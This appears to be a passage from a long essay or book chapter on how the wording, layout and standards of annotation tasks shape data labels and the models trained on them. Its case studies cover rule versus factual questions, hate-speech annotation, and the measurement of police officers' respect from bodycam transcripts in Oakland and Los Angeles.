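Whoever settles on a definition still has to turn it into a question. The newspaper could ask annotators "Does this comment contain an insult?" and delete every comment that gets a yes. Or it could show them its rule against insults and ask "Does this comment break the rule?" If any insult breaks the rule, the two questions should get the same answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that people who answered the rule question were more lenient.

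### Four invented rules

The researchers wrote rules for four settings. Each rule listed three features, and an item with any one of them broke the rule. None of the features required specialist knowledge or a guess about someone's intentions, but several left room for opinion, such as how big a "large" dog is. For each setting, the researchers took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets.

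One group of annotators answered factual questions about whether each of the three features was present, without seeing any rule. The researchers then counted one or more yeses as a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item. All came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and lived in the United States or Canada. Nobody could join both groups for the same setting.

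| Setting | Features that break the rule | Annotators (factual / rule) | Extra violations from factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | Much bare skin; text or images on clothing; short shorts or skirt | 439 / 601 | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 241 / 262 | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive-looking | 402 / 573 | 15 to 20 points |
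| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | 268 / 258 | Under 8 points |

The last column compares the average share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation. Suppose 11 of 20 people say that a plate of pasta with a little salad has less than a full serving of vegetables, while 8 of 20 say that it breaks the school's policy. That 15-point gap reverses the majority's verdict on the plate. Annotators who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

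The evidence is weaker for comments than for meals. When the researchers tested each item separately, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. At the usual 5% significance level, that many comments can differ by chance, so the shift for comments is visible only in the average. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. An ordinary sample would contain more easy cases and probably show a smaller gap.

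### Harsher models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of label and scored them against the rule group's answers on held-back items. In all four settings, the models trained on factual answers were less accurate and more likely to flag items that the rule group had passed. They lost as much accuracy as models do when 20 to 40% random noise is added to the training labels, or when 50 to 95% of the data is discarded. For comments, switching to rule answers improved accuracy by 5.5%, whereas keeping the factual answers and moving to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. However, the comment models varied a lot between training runs, and for some of them the difference was not significant in a paired test.

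These results depend on the choice of answer key. If Balagopalan and colleagues had scored the models against the factual answers, the models trained on rule answers would presumably have looked too lenient. They defend their choice by arguing that such systems exist to reproduce people's judgements. They also note that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. But they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically.

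There is a reasonable case for using factual answers to decide whether a rule is broken. If a school bans meals with a lot of fried food, an annotator who sees a lot of fried food and lets it pass has changed the policy without telling anyone. Such leniency may also favour some people over others. In a preliminary analysis of the comments, the model trained on factual answers predicted more violations than the model trained on judgements of whether a rule was broken, by 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women. The 1.1-point difference between these gaps is too small to settle much.

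A developer can ask annotators either question, but problems arise when labels collected for one purpose are used for the other. Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective API as an example of factual labels used to enforce rules. A newspaper that deletes every comment above some toxicity score is treating annotators' descriptions as judgements that a rule was broken, which the annotators never made.

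### Why people hesitate to call a violation

The people who saw the rule may have answered differently because it also told them the setting. What counts as "much bare skin", for example, depends on whether the clothes are for an office or a party. To check this, the researchers gave a third group the factual questions together with the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from the rule group's, and for meals and dogs they did not differ significantly from those of the group that had no context.

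Three factual questions give an annotator three chances to say yes, but this does not seem to explain the gap. Someone who wrongly sees each absent feature 10% of the time, with independent mistakes, would produce a false violation 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If this caused the gap, going through the features before giving a verdict should have made people in the rule group harsher, but it did not. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference either. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects. Differences in age and gender between the groups did not account for the gap.

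Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Let *p* be an annotator's confidence that a dog is large, *a* the cost of wrongly saying that it is, and *b* the cost of wrongly saying that it isn't. Saying yes has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)a < pb, or p > a / (a + b)

If both kinds of error seem equally bad, the annotator says yes when more than 50% confident. If a wrong accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 67%. An annotator who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then call it large but say that its owner had not broken the rule.

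If this account is right, answers to the two questions should differ most on close calls. They did for meals, where the share of items with significantly different labels rose from 37.8% to 63.3% when counting only items on which at least a fifth of the factual group had disagreed with the rest. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly, because they did not vary what would happen to a rule-breaker.

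Experiments on excuses partly support this. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw told people about a driver whose faulty speedometer showed 55 miles per hour, the legal limit, when she was actually doing 60. Across this and four similar stories, only 56% of 150 participants said the main character had broken the rules. When the researchers described a chess player who overran a time limit without a clear excuse, 93 of 95 participants said he had broken the rules. Participants were also more willing to say that a blameless person had broken a rule when they could call the breach unintentional, which suggests that many had said no to avoid implying blame.

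Excuses can explain little of the gap directly, because a photograph of a school lunch shows no excuse like a faulty speedometer, and people with no excuse to consider almost all agreed. The more relevant finding is that "she broke the rule" sounds like an accusation, which might make people reluctant to say it when they are unsure what they are looking at.

People also consider a rule's purpose when they judge whether it has been broken. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about a restaurant with the rule "No Dogs Permitted", which was meant to prevent disturbance. A blind customer with a quiet guide dog breaks the rule as worded but causes no disturbance, while a customer with a naughty monkey causes a disturbance without breaking the rule as worded. Both wording and purpose influenced people's verdicts, and the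 language models in the study showed the same pattern. An annotator who answers only "Is there a dog?" can't make an exception for the guide dog.

People's moral views also affect whether they judge a rule to be broken. In the first experiment in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 127 students on a law course rated whether characters had broken various rules. Acting against a rule's purpose raised the rating by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale when the purpose was good, but by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was immoral. In later experiments, people departed further from a rule's wording when they had to answer quickly. Crowdworkers paid by the item have a reason to hurry, so their own morality may affect their answers to a rule question more than it would affect a slower reader's.

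### The same question on different screens

Labels can change even when every annotator gets the same definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of one task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. In each version, three annotators judged whether each of the same 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

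| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| One screen each, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| One screen each, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

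The fourth arrangement produced a quarter more hate-speech labels than the first. Kern and colleagues suspect that most teams use the first, because it takes the fewest clicks. They also suggest that annotators may have labelled less well on their second pass through a batch because they were tired, which would fit the fourth arrangement having a lower rate of offensive labels than the fifth.

The researchers trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, separately on the labels from each arrangement. On offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four agreed with each other (0.86 or more). Some disagreement would have arisen anyway, because each arrangement had its own annotators. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes and tested on labels from all five arrangements,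 differed only modestly between models, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Models also did no better on test labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the others.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, repeated the exercise with seven language models annotating the same tweets. Asking both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' rate by 2.7, so a developer who ran a pilot study with people would have wrongly expected the models' rate to fall. The researchers did not train classifiers on these labels, so the effect on later models is untested.

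The order of the items may also matter. An annotator working on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to score texts lower after several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a mild insult may look milder after ten vicious ones.

Examples in the instructions also influence what annotators write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of what the crowdworkers wrote. In one part of a dataset on reasoning about time, every example asked "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions, although "What is the duration of" would have worked just as well.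 When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing examples, the patterns became much rarer, which is good evidence that the workers had copied them from the examples.

Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions that followed the copied pattern. These models had an average F1 score of 55.9 on test questions that also followed it and 42.2 on the rest. Larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0. Because the test questions contained the same patterns as the training questions, the overall scores overstated how well the models could do the task.

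These crowdworkers wrote text, whereas the newspaper's annotators only judge it, so the effect may not be the same size. Still, if every example of disrespect in a guideline contains a swear word, annotators could easily learn to look for swearing.

### The annotator's view or a written standard

Besides choosing between a factual question and a rule question, a team must decide whose standard annotators should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators are asked for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they are all asked to apply one written standard.

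Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey. It suits a newspaper that wants to know which comments divide its readers, or to predict how a particular group would react. As with any survey, the newspaper must decide whose views it wants and recruit enough of those people to judge each comment. Three or five crowdworkers cannot represent a readership, and taking their majority vote discards the differences of opinion that the survey was supposed to record.

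Prescriptive annotation suits a company that must enforce a policy consistently. The company can treat disagreement between annotators as an error to fix, because either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines fail to settle the case. Writing the guidelines and training annotators to apply them takes a lot of work. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

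Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by giving three groups of 20 British crowdworkers 200 tweets, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second, but with a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

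| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The third group had a definition to apply, but its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. A one-sentence definition of hate speech or toxicity apparently leaves annotators to fill in the rest from their own beliefs.

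Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall into this middle ground and serve neither purpose well. Suppose five of the newspaper's annotators read a short definition, and three of them then call a comment disrespectful. The newspaper cannot report a 60–40 split in opinion, because it asked the annotators to apply a definition. It also cannot correct the other two, because the definition does not show that they were wrong. A model trained on the majority's answers then applies a mix of the policy and the personal views of whoever happened to label each comment.

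Detailed guidelines reduce this problem but don't remove it. For *ParsHate* (2026), three native speakers of Persian labelled 10,000 tweets under a prescriptive scheme with detailed instructions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on implicit hate, which includes sarcasm and historical allusions. Guideline writers can list slurs much more easily than they can anticipate every allusion.

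Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches ask about facts, since neither asks directly whether a post violates a policy. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because "Does this post meet the criteria?" already resembles a question about a rule. But how detailed the guidelines are and which question annotators answer are separate choices. The newspaper could write twenty pages on what counts as an insult and then ask either whether a comment contains one or whether it breaks the rule. Neither group tested the combinations, so their results do not show whether detailed guidelines would make people who judge violations less lenient.

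### Who writes the standard

Detailed instructions produce agreement by settling disputed cases in advance, as with the mocked councillor. A kappa of 0.78 therefore shows that annotators followed the guidelines, not that the guidelines are fair. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, similarly objects that researchers' own frames of reference can shape the categories even where annotators have little freedom. Röttger and colleagues concede that somebody has to choose which belief to encode, and that the choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people take no part in it.

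Their defence is that people can see a written standard and argue with it, which is similar to Wallach and colleagues' case for writing definitions down. This is a good reason to prefer written guidelines for moderation, but only if the guidelines are published. Perspective's users still lack the full guidelines behind its labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, found that authors often reported how they recruited annotators but said much less about whether they trained them or how they resolved disagreements. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to also disclose the exact question annotators were asked, so that a buyer can tell whether they described an item or judged it.

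Annotators can also help to revise the standard. For *ALTO* (2026), a dataset on online gender-based violence, the researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements. The meetings exposed gaps in the guidelines, so the researchers rewrote them and had the annotators relabel the earlier items. This gave the annotators some influence over the standard they applied, although the discussions started from categories the researchers had chosen.

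## Measuring police officers' respect for drivers in Oakland and Los Angeles

Many American police officers wear cameras that record their traffic stops, but nobody watches most of the footage. Two research teams have used it to measure how respectfully officers treat drivers. Earlier research found that people who feel an officer respected them are more likely to think the police are fair and to cooperate with them. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice, because it concerns how an authority treats people and not only what it decides.

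Both teams had to turn respect into labels that a model could learn from. In Oakland, a team from Stanford University had readers score single remarks from transcripts and then averaged the scores. In Los Angeles, a team led by the University of Southern California (USC) asked residents what makes a stop good or bad, then had people with different experiences of the police watch whole stops and explain their ratings.

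### Five adjectives and 414 remarks

In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (2017), Voigt, Camp and colleagues studied stops that the Oakland police made in April 2014. Professionals transcribed 183 hours of footage from 981 stops, 682 of Black drivers and 299 of white drivers. The transcripts contained 36,738 usable remarks by 245 officers.

The researchers picked 414 officer remarks at random and showed each to at least ten raters, along with what the driver had just said. The raters scored how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was, each on a four-point scale. The researchers removed names and places and did not mention the driver's race or gender. They relied on the raters' own everyday understanding of the five adjectives, which makes this descriptive annotation in Röttger and colleagues' terms.

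Seventy people rated the remarks. Thirty-nine were women, and the average age was 25.3. The paper's main text does not give their race, where they lived, how the researchers recruited them or whether the police had ever stopped them. Each person rated one of seven batches of 60 remarks, so all the labels in a batch came from the same ten or so people.

To measure reliability, the researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely the averages from one panel of raters would match those from another panel like it. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across the five scales, which they describe as moderate to high agreement. But alpha rises with the size of the panel, so it can be high even when individuals often disagree. For n raters whose scores have an average correlation of r with each other, it is approximately

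α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten raters, an alpha of 0.91 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50 between any two of them, and an alpha of 0.73 to a correlation of only 0.21. The Oakland averages were therefore fairly repeatable, although two raters who read the same remark often judged it differently. The Wikipedia study also had ten annotators per comment, and its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 looked poor, but by the same formula they would score about 0.89 on the measure used for Oakland.

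Scores on the five scales tended to rise and fall together. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces several overlapping measures with a few uncorrelated ones. Two components accounted for 93.2% of the variation. The first, which the researchers named Respect, accounted for 71.3% and combined the impartial, respectful, friendly and polite scales, with a smaller contribution from the formal scale. The second, which they named Formality, accounted for 21.9% and consisted mostly of the formal scale.

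Respect in this sense is a blend in which friendliness counts as well as respectfulness, and no rater scored it directly. An officer who is proper but distant may therefore get a high score for Formality and a middling one for Respect, though a driver who values reserve might find that officer more respectful than a friendlier one. The blend also depends on the five adjectives the researchers chose. If they had asked how well the officer listened, or how clearly he explained himself, the first component would have been a different blend, and they could still reasonably have called it respect.

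### Why "my man" costs an officer points

The rated remarks made up 1.1% of the data. To score the rest, the researchers wrote software that counts features of an officer's language. They took the features from theories of politeness, in which speakers soften anything that restricts a listener's freedom or threatens their self-image. A traffic stop consists largely of such acts. An officer can reduce the imposition with "please" or "sorry", or show goodwill with a greeting, thanks or "drive safely".

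They then fitted a linear regression to the raters' scores:

Respect = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the count of one feature in the remark, on a logarithmic scale, and each w is the weight that best fits the scores. Apologies, thanks, reassurance and concern for the driver's safety raised the score. Informal titles such as "my man" lowered it, as did stumbles such as "that- that's", which the researchers had included as a sign of an anxious officer.

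The deduction for "my man" is the same regardless of who is speaking and who is being addressed. The phrase may be friendly between two men of similar age and background, but presumptuous from an officer to a much older stranger. Raters saw only the words, so they could not tell these cases apart. The researchers had good reason to hide the driver's race, which kept raters' racial attitudes from directly affecting the scores, but people also use such information to interpret an informal title.

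Counting polite features can also give a high score to a remark that a driver would resent. "Sorry to bother you, sir, but could I ask what brings you to this neighbourhood?" contains an apology, a formal title and a softened request, but the driver may still take it to mean that he doesn't belong there.

The model explained about a quarter of the variation in the Respect scores (an adjusted R² of 0.258). This figure comes from the same 414 remarks used to fit the model, so it is probably slightly too high. The model's typical error for Respect was 0.840, almost the same as the average rater's error of 0.842 when compared with the other raters. For Formality, the model's error was 0.882, worse than the average rater's 0.764.

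Voigt and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is true for Respect, but it is a weak test, because the scores are standardised and a model that gave every remark the average score would have a typical error of about 1. The comparison also treats the model's errors as equivalent to the raters' errors. Different raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel in an average. The model repeats its mistakes across all 36,738 remarks, so if it undervalues a friendly "my man", it does so every time.

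Averaging the ratings hides disagreement before the regression begins. A remark that ten raters all score 3 out of 4 has the same average as one that five raters score 2 and five score 4. If raters who had often been stopped by police gave the lower scores, nobody could tell from the averages.

Other researchers cannot easily check this by showing the 414 remarks to new raters, such as a panel of Oakland drivers, because Stanford NLP Group's *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data* omits the transcripts to protect privacy. It does include anonymised data for all three parts of the study, so they can rerun the regressions.

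### What the racial gap depends on

The raters scored remarks to Black drivers 0.23 points lower for respectfulness than remarks to white drivers, and 0.16 to 0.26 points lower on the other four scales. On the combined components, officers scored higher for Respect with white drivers, but the difference was only just significant. They scored equally for Formality with both groups.

The model's scores showed the same pattern in the full dataset. White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely than white drivers to hear one from the least respectful tenth. Assuming remarks were divided between the two groups in the same proportion as stops, about 13.4% of remarks to white drivers and 8.5% of remarks to Black drivers were in the top tenth, while 7.0% and 11.3%, respectively, were in the bottom tenth.

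The researchers tested several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stops or the people differed | Adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, searches and the outcome of the stop | Gap remained |
| Black drivers had committed worse offences | Added Oakland officers' ratings of severity for 869 stops | Gap remained |
| Tense stops caused the gap | Kept only the 781 stops without a search or arrest | Gap remained |
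| Officers speak differently in high-crime areas | Added local crime rates and business density for 965 stops | Neither predicted Respect |
| A few officers caused the gap | Compared the 90 officers who had stopped both Black and white drivers | No small group of extreme officers explained it |

The first adjustment may have made the gap look too small. If officers search Black drivers more readily, any disrespect that comes with those searches is part of the difference in treatment, but adjusting for searches removes it from the measured gap.

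The finding does not depend on the raters having typical standards, because a bias that is the same for every remark cancels out of the comparison between the two groups:

measured gap = real gap + (bias for remarks to white drivers − bias for remarks to Black drivers)

The raters' bias affects the measured gap in respect only if it is larger for one group of drivers than for the other. That could happen if officers used some expression more often with Black drivers and the raters judged that expression differently than the drivers would.

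Raters may have misjudged informal titles such as "my man". In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) found that New York officers used more casual language, direct commands and profanity with Black and Hispanic civilians than with white ones. If Oakland officers did the same, and some Black drivers heard "my man" as friendly, the Oakland model overstated the racial gap in respect. The model understated the gap if raters missed the insinuation in polite questions about what a driver was doing in the area.

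The Oakland researchers considered the objection that officers were simply more casual with Black drivers, but rejected it because the driver's race did not predict the Formality score. This only partly answers the objection, because informal titles also lower the Respect score, which principal component analysis had made uncorrelated with Formality. The researchers report that their results did not change when they removed stumbles and commands about keeping hands on the wheel, but the main text describes no such check for informal titles.

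Outsiders' misunderstanding of friendly idioms still can't easily explain the whole gap. The raters also saw a difference in politeness and impartiality, and swearing or barking orders is not a friendly idiom. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the gap better than its size.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Voigt and colleagues accept that drivers' words and behaviour may contribute. But they found the gap even in the first 5% of each stop, before the driver had much chance to speak. Officers also became more respectful as stops went on, and did so faster with white drivers.

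The New York study mostly avoids contested ratings by counting legally significant phrases. Officers seeking consent to a search used the word "search" in about 46% of encounters and "consent" in about 13%. They used both words and asked a confirming question in only 3.2%. Anyone with a transcript can check these counts, but they measure something narrower than respect, because an officer can ask for consent in the proper words and still show obvious contempt.

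### Asking Los Angeles what a good stop is

USC's Everyday Respect project began by asking people what good communication in a traffic stop means. According to LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops*, the researchers heard from thousands of residents in surveys and interviews, including working officers and organisations critical of the police. They also rode along with officers of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and read the department's training materials. People mentioned respect more often than any other feature of a good stop.

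People meant different things by respect. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024) reports that Black and Latino interviewees often connected traffic stops with a fear of violence. One Black man worried that a single misstep could "make the situation so much worse", while a white woman worried about a fine or points on her licence. To him, an officer's calm explanation is evidence that he will get home safely, but to her it may be little more than good manners. A panel made up only of people like her could agree perfectly on what respect looks like without knowing why it matters so much to him.

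Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, combined this fieldwork with the training materials and the theory of procedural justice to write a rubric, a structured list of what can make an officer's conduct respectful or disrespectful:

| Element | Respectful | Disrespectful |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Warmth, empathy, apologies, thanks | Insults, bias, needless escalation, wasting the driver's time |
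| Professional | Greeting, introduction, formal language, composure | Opening with an order, slang, sarcasm, mockery |
| Communicative | Giving the reason for the stop, asking for the driver's side, explaining options, saying when the driver may leave | Interrupting, or leaving out any of these |

A fourth part lists circumstances that may affect a judgement without being respectful or disrespectful in themselves, such as a driver's threats or traffic noise.

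Much of what the Los Angeles rubric covers can't be judged from a single remark, such as whether the officer explained the stop or left the driver on the kerb for half an hour. The rubric also counts formality as part of respect, whereas the Oakland analysis separated the two. TrustStat, a tool described by the National Institute of Justice, treats respect, neutrality, participation and trust as four separate parts of procedural justice. An officer who never lets the driver explain would lose points for respect under the Los Angeles rubric, but presumably for participation in TrustStat. Scores from the three tools are therefore not comparable, even though each includes something called respect.

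The Everyday Respect project consulted residents, who were especially concerned about officers implying that a driver does not belong in a neighbourhood, so it had annotators record such remarks. The project's presentation to the city's police commissioners, *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), notes that these remarks may also be appropriate and effective investigative questions, but the rubric gives them as an example of bias. An officer and a resident who disagree about such a question could both have taken part in the fieldwork, but the project still had to choose between their views in the rubric.

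### Watching whole stops

The project sampled 1,000 stops at random, half with a search and half without. Its 42 annotators spent 13,000 hours on the footage. They included former officers, people with a history of arrest, and residents of various ages, races and professions. They earned $17.28 to $30 an hour, so wages alone must have totalled between about $225,000 and $390,000.

Annotators rated how respectfully the officer had acted on a five-point scale from "very disrespectful" to "very respectful", and explained their rating in their own words. They did not calculate the rating from the rubric. They also rated the driver's respect for the officer. The researchers later used a language model to mark which entries of the rubric each explanation mentioned.

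| | Oakland | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who shaped the definition | Researchers | Researchers, residents and police |
| What annotators judged | One remark in writing | A whole stop on video |
| Driver's race | Hidden | Often visible |
| Annotators' backgrounds | Mostly unreported | Chosen to differ |
| Disagreement | Averaged | Kept, with reasons |

Each approach has an advantage that the other lacks. The Los Angeles annotators could hear sarcasm and see an officer's hand move to his gun, but they could also see the driver. If some annotators expected officers to be less courteous to certain drivers, or were quicker to suspect disrespect towards those drivers, that would have affected their ratings.

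In their February 2026 preprint, Golazizian and colleagues report that annotators rated officers with a perceived foreign accent much lower for respect, by 1.36 in their statistical model. They also rated drivers 1.51 lower when the officer had such an accent. Misunderstandings may have made these stops worse for everyone, or annotators may have disliked the accents. Either would produce the same labels, so it is hard to rule out annotator bias from the ratings. A model that uses only transcripts cannot detect an accent, but the project planned later models that also use audio, and these could learn to rate such officers lower.

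### Two people standing for a group

The preprint compares three groups of annotators: police-affiliated, justice-system-impacted and other residents. Police-affiliated annotators rated officers' respect 0.53 higher than other residents did, and justice-system-impacted annotators rated it 0.55 higher. Annotators' race, gender and age made no significant difference. Golazizian and colleagues conclude that experience with the criminal justice system was the main influence on how annotators judged the police.

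The evidence for this is thin. Only two of the 27 annotators in the analysis were justice-system-impacted. They gave officers an average of 4.07, compared with 3.69 and 3.61 for the other groups. With only two people in a group, the group bias in the earlier equation is almost impossible to separate from individual bias.

Suppose personal standards vary between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that background has no effect at all. The difference between the average of two people and the average of 25 others then has a standard deviation of

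0.5 × √(1/2 + 1/25) ≈ 0.37

A gap of about 0.4, like the one in the preprint, would not be unusual. To rule out chance, the project would need ratings from more people in the group, rather than more ratings from the same two people.

The result for police-affiliated annotators has a different weakness, because it depends heavily on how the researchers made a statistical adjustment. The group's average differed from that of the other residents by only 0.08 points before the adjustment and by 0.53 after it. The adjustment may be right, for example if the groups watched different stops.

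The failure to find an effect of race, gender or age is also weak evidence that there is none. Few of the 27 annotators can have shared any one combination of race, gender and age group. If the researchers estimated the effect of an annotator's race about as precisely as the effect of police affiliation, they would have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 points. The interviews had already suggested that respect has a different significance for Black and white drivers, and there are too few ratings to overturn that.

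Golazizian and colleagues also describe an inverse pattern, in which former officers rated drivers as more respectful and formerly incarcerated people rated officers as more respectful. But the police-affiliated annotators also rated officers more highly, so they may simply have given higher ratings in general.

The groups are loosely defined. The preprint uses "formerly incarcerated" for people whom the presentation to the commissioners describes as having a history of arrest, which is much more common. One of the model's prompts describes an annotator affiliated with law enforcement personally or through family, so the police-affiliated group may include officers' relatives who have never made a stop. Annotators had to work at LAPD headquarters because the footage could not leave the building. The people who most fear or resent the police would probably be the least willing to work there,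 which might help explain why the two justice-system-impacted annotators were so favourable to officers.

### Predicting one annotator's view

Golazizian and colleagues trained a model to predict what a particular person would say, rather than averaging the annotators' ratings. They took Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on transcripts of the stops together with annotators' ratings and explanations. The prompt described the annotator, for instance as a 28-year-old Black woman with a personal or family connection to law enforcement. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of explanations, using the rubric to decide which one in each pair was better.

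Fine-tuning substantially improved on the original model, and the later training on pairs improved the explanations a little more. The researchers scored how well the model's explanations matched the annotators' in which parts of the rubric they mentioned. This score rose from 65.3% to 67.4% for officers and from 68.1% to 69.9% for drivers.

According to the paper's abstract, the approach improved both ratings and explanations for all three groups, but the preprint's figures are more mixed. For ratings of officers, training on pairs reduced the average error for police-affiliated annotators from 0.74 to 0.70 points but raised it for other residents from 0.57 to 0.64. The claim about ratings is therefore better supported for fine-tuning than for rubric-based training.

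It is also unclear how much the annotator's background contributed. The researchers included it because it had helped the model before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also taught the model how these annotators used the five-point scale and how they wrote, which could have improved its predictions without any information about who they were. A good test would be to give the fine-tuned model a false background and see how much worse it predicts.

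The model predicted the ratings of the justice-system-impacted annotators best, with an average error of 0.35 points for officers. This may be weak evidence that it captures their perspective, because consistent raters are easy to predict. If someone gives 70% of officers a 4 and the rest a 3 or 5, a program that always predicts 4 will have an average error of 0.30. The group had two people, so one or two consistent raters would be enough to produce a low error.

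The model also had less information than the annotators, who had watched the stops. A "sir" said with contempt may have lowered a rating even though it looks polite in the transcript. The annotators' written explanations contain only some of what the transcript leaves out. When the researchers hid any mention of the rating and gave the explanations to five language models, the models recovered the exact rating about 60% of the time and were usually off by one point when they were wrong.

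### From describing patterns to choosing officers

In August 2024, the Everyday Respect project reported to the Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners on the views of residents and police. In December 2025, it presented its first results from the footage, which came from human annotators rather than a model. LAist reported that in stops without a search, officers treated Black drivers with more respect than Hispanic drivers, and drivers who looked wealthier with more respect than those who looked poorer. The researchers found no significant difference between white and non-white drivers in these stops. In stops with a search, they found no significant differences by race or wealth.

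This does not contradict the Oakland study. The two studies differed in city, decade and measure, and the Los Angeles sample was small for such comparisons. Among stops with a search, the analysis of respect included 174 Black drivers but only 17 white ones. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the gap between these groups would need to exceed about 0.4 points to be significant. The Oakland raters' gap of 0.23 on a four-point scale is equivalent to about 0.3 on a five-point scale, so the Los Angeles researchers would probably have missed a gap of that size.

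The annotators also recorded verbal attacks and insults, which are easier to identify than disrespect in general. Officers insulted drivers in 20 stops with a search and 6 without, and drivers insulted officers in 40 stops with a search and 12 without. How often officers insulted drivers did not vary with the driver's race. But officers' insults were so rare that an index based on them would give almost every officer a perfect score, including one who was cold, sarcastic and never explained the stop.

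The Everyday Respect project told the commissioners that it aimed to describe patterns across the 1,000 stops, not to evaluate an officer's conduct in any single stop. That limit is appropriate when annotators disagree on the labels, although even a general average would need to account for the project's deliberate choice to fill half of the sample with stops that involved searches. The planned uses go further. The project intends to apply its models to about 30,000 stops and release the models publicly, and its website describes them as automatically rating the "appropriateness" of communication. Benjamin Graham, the USC political scientist who coordinates the project, told LAist that departments could use such a tool to find respectful officers for promotion or for jobs training others. At the time, it was uncertain whether the LAPD would use the tool.

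Choosing officers for promotion requires a score for each officer. Averaging over hundreds of stops would not remove a bias that recurs across them. If the model gives lower scores for a foreign accent, an officer with one will lose points in every stop. An officer assigned to a district where stops more often involve searches could also score lower, because annotators rated officers as less respectful in stops with searches.

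Adding video might not solve the problem, even if it restored the gestures and expressions missing from transcripts. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models failed to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun, in one case out of four. A reviewer can look up the right answer for those details, but to check an officer's respect score, they would have to decide whose judgement to compare it with. Residents and officers may want different people to make that judgement.

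## Hate-speech labels and African American English

The Oakland researchers had no scores from drivers, so they could not check whether raters had mistaken a friendly "my man" for disrespect. Studies of hate speech have come closer to tracing such a mistake from annotators' labels to a model's predictions. Many of them concern African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Many Black Americans don't use AAE in every setting, and some other people use it too. AAE has its own grammar and vocabulary. For instance, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API once scored the AAE sentence 95% for toxicity and the other sentence 6%.

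### From labels to false alarms

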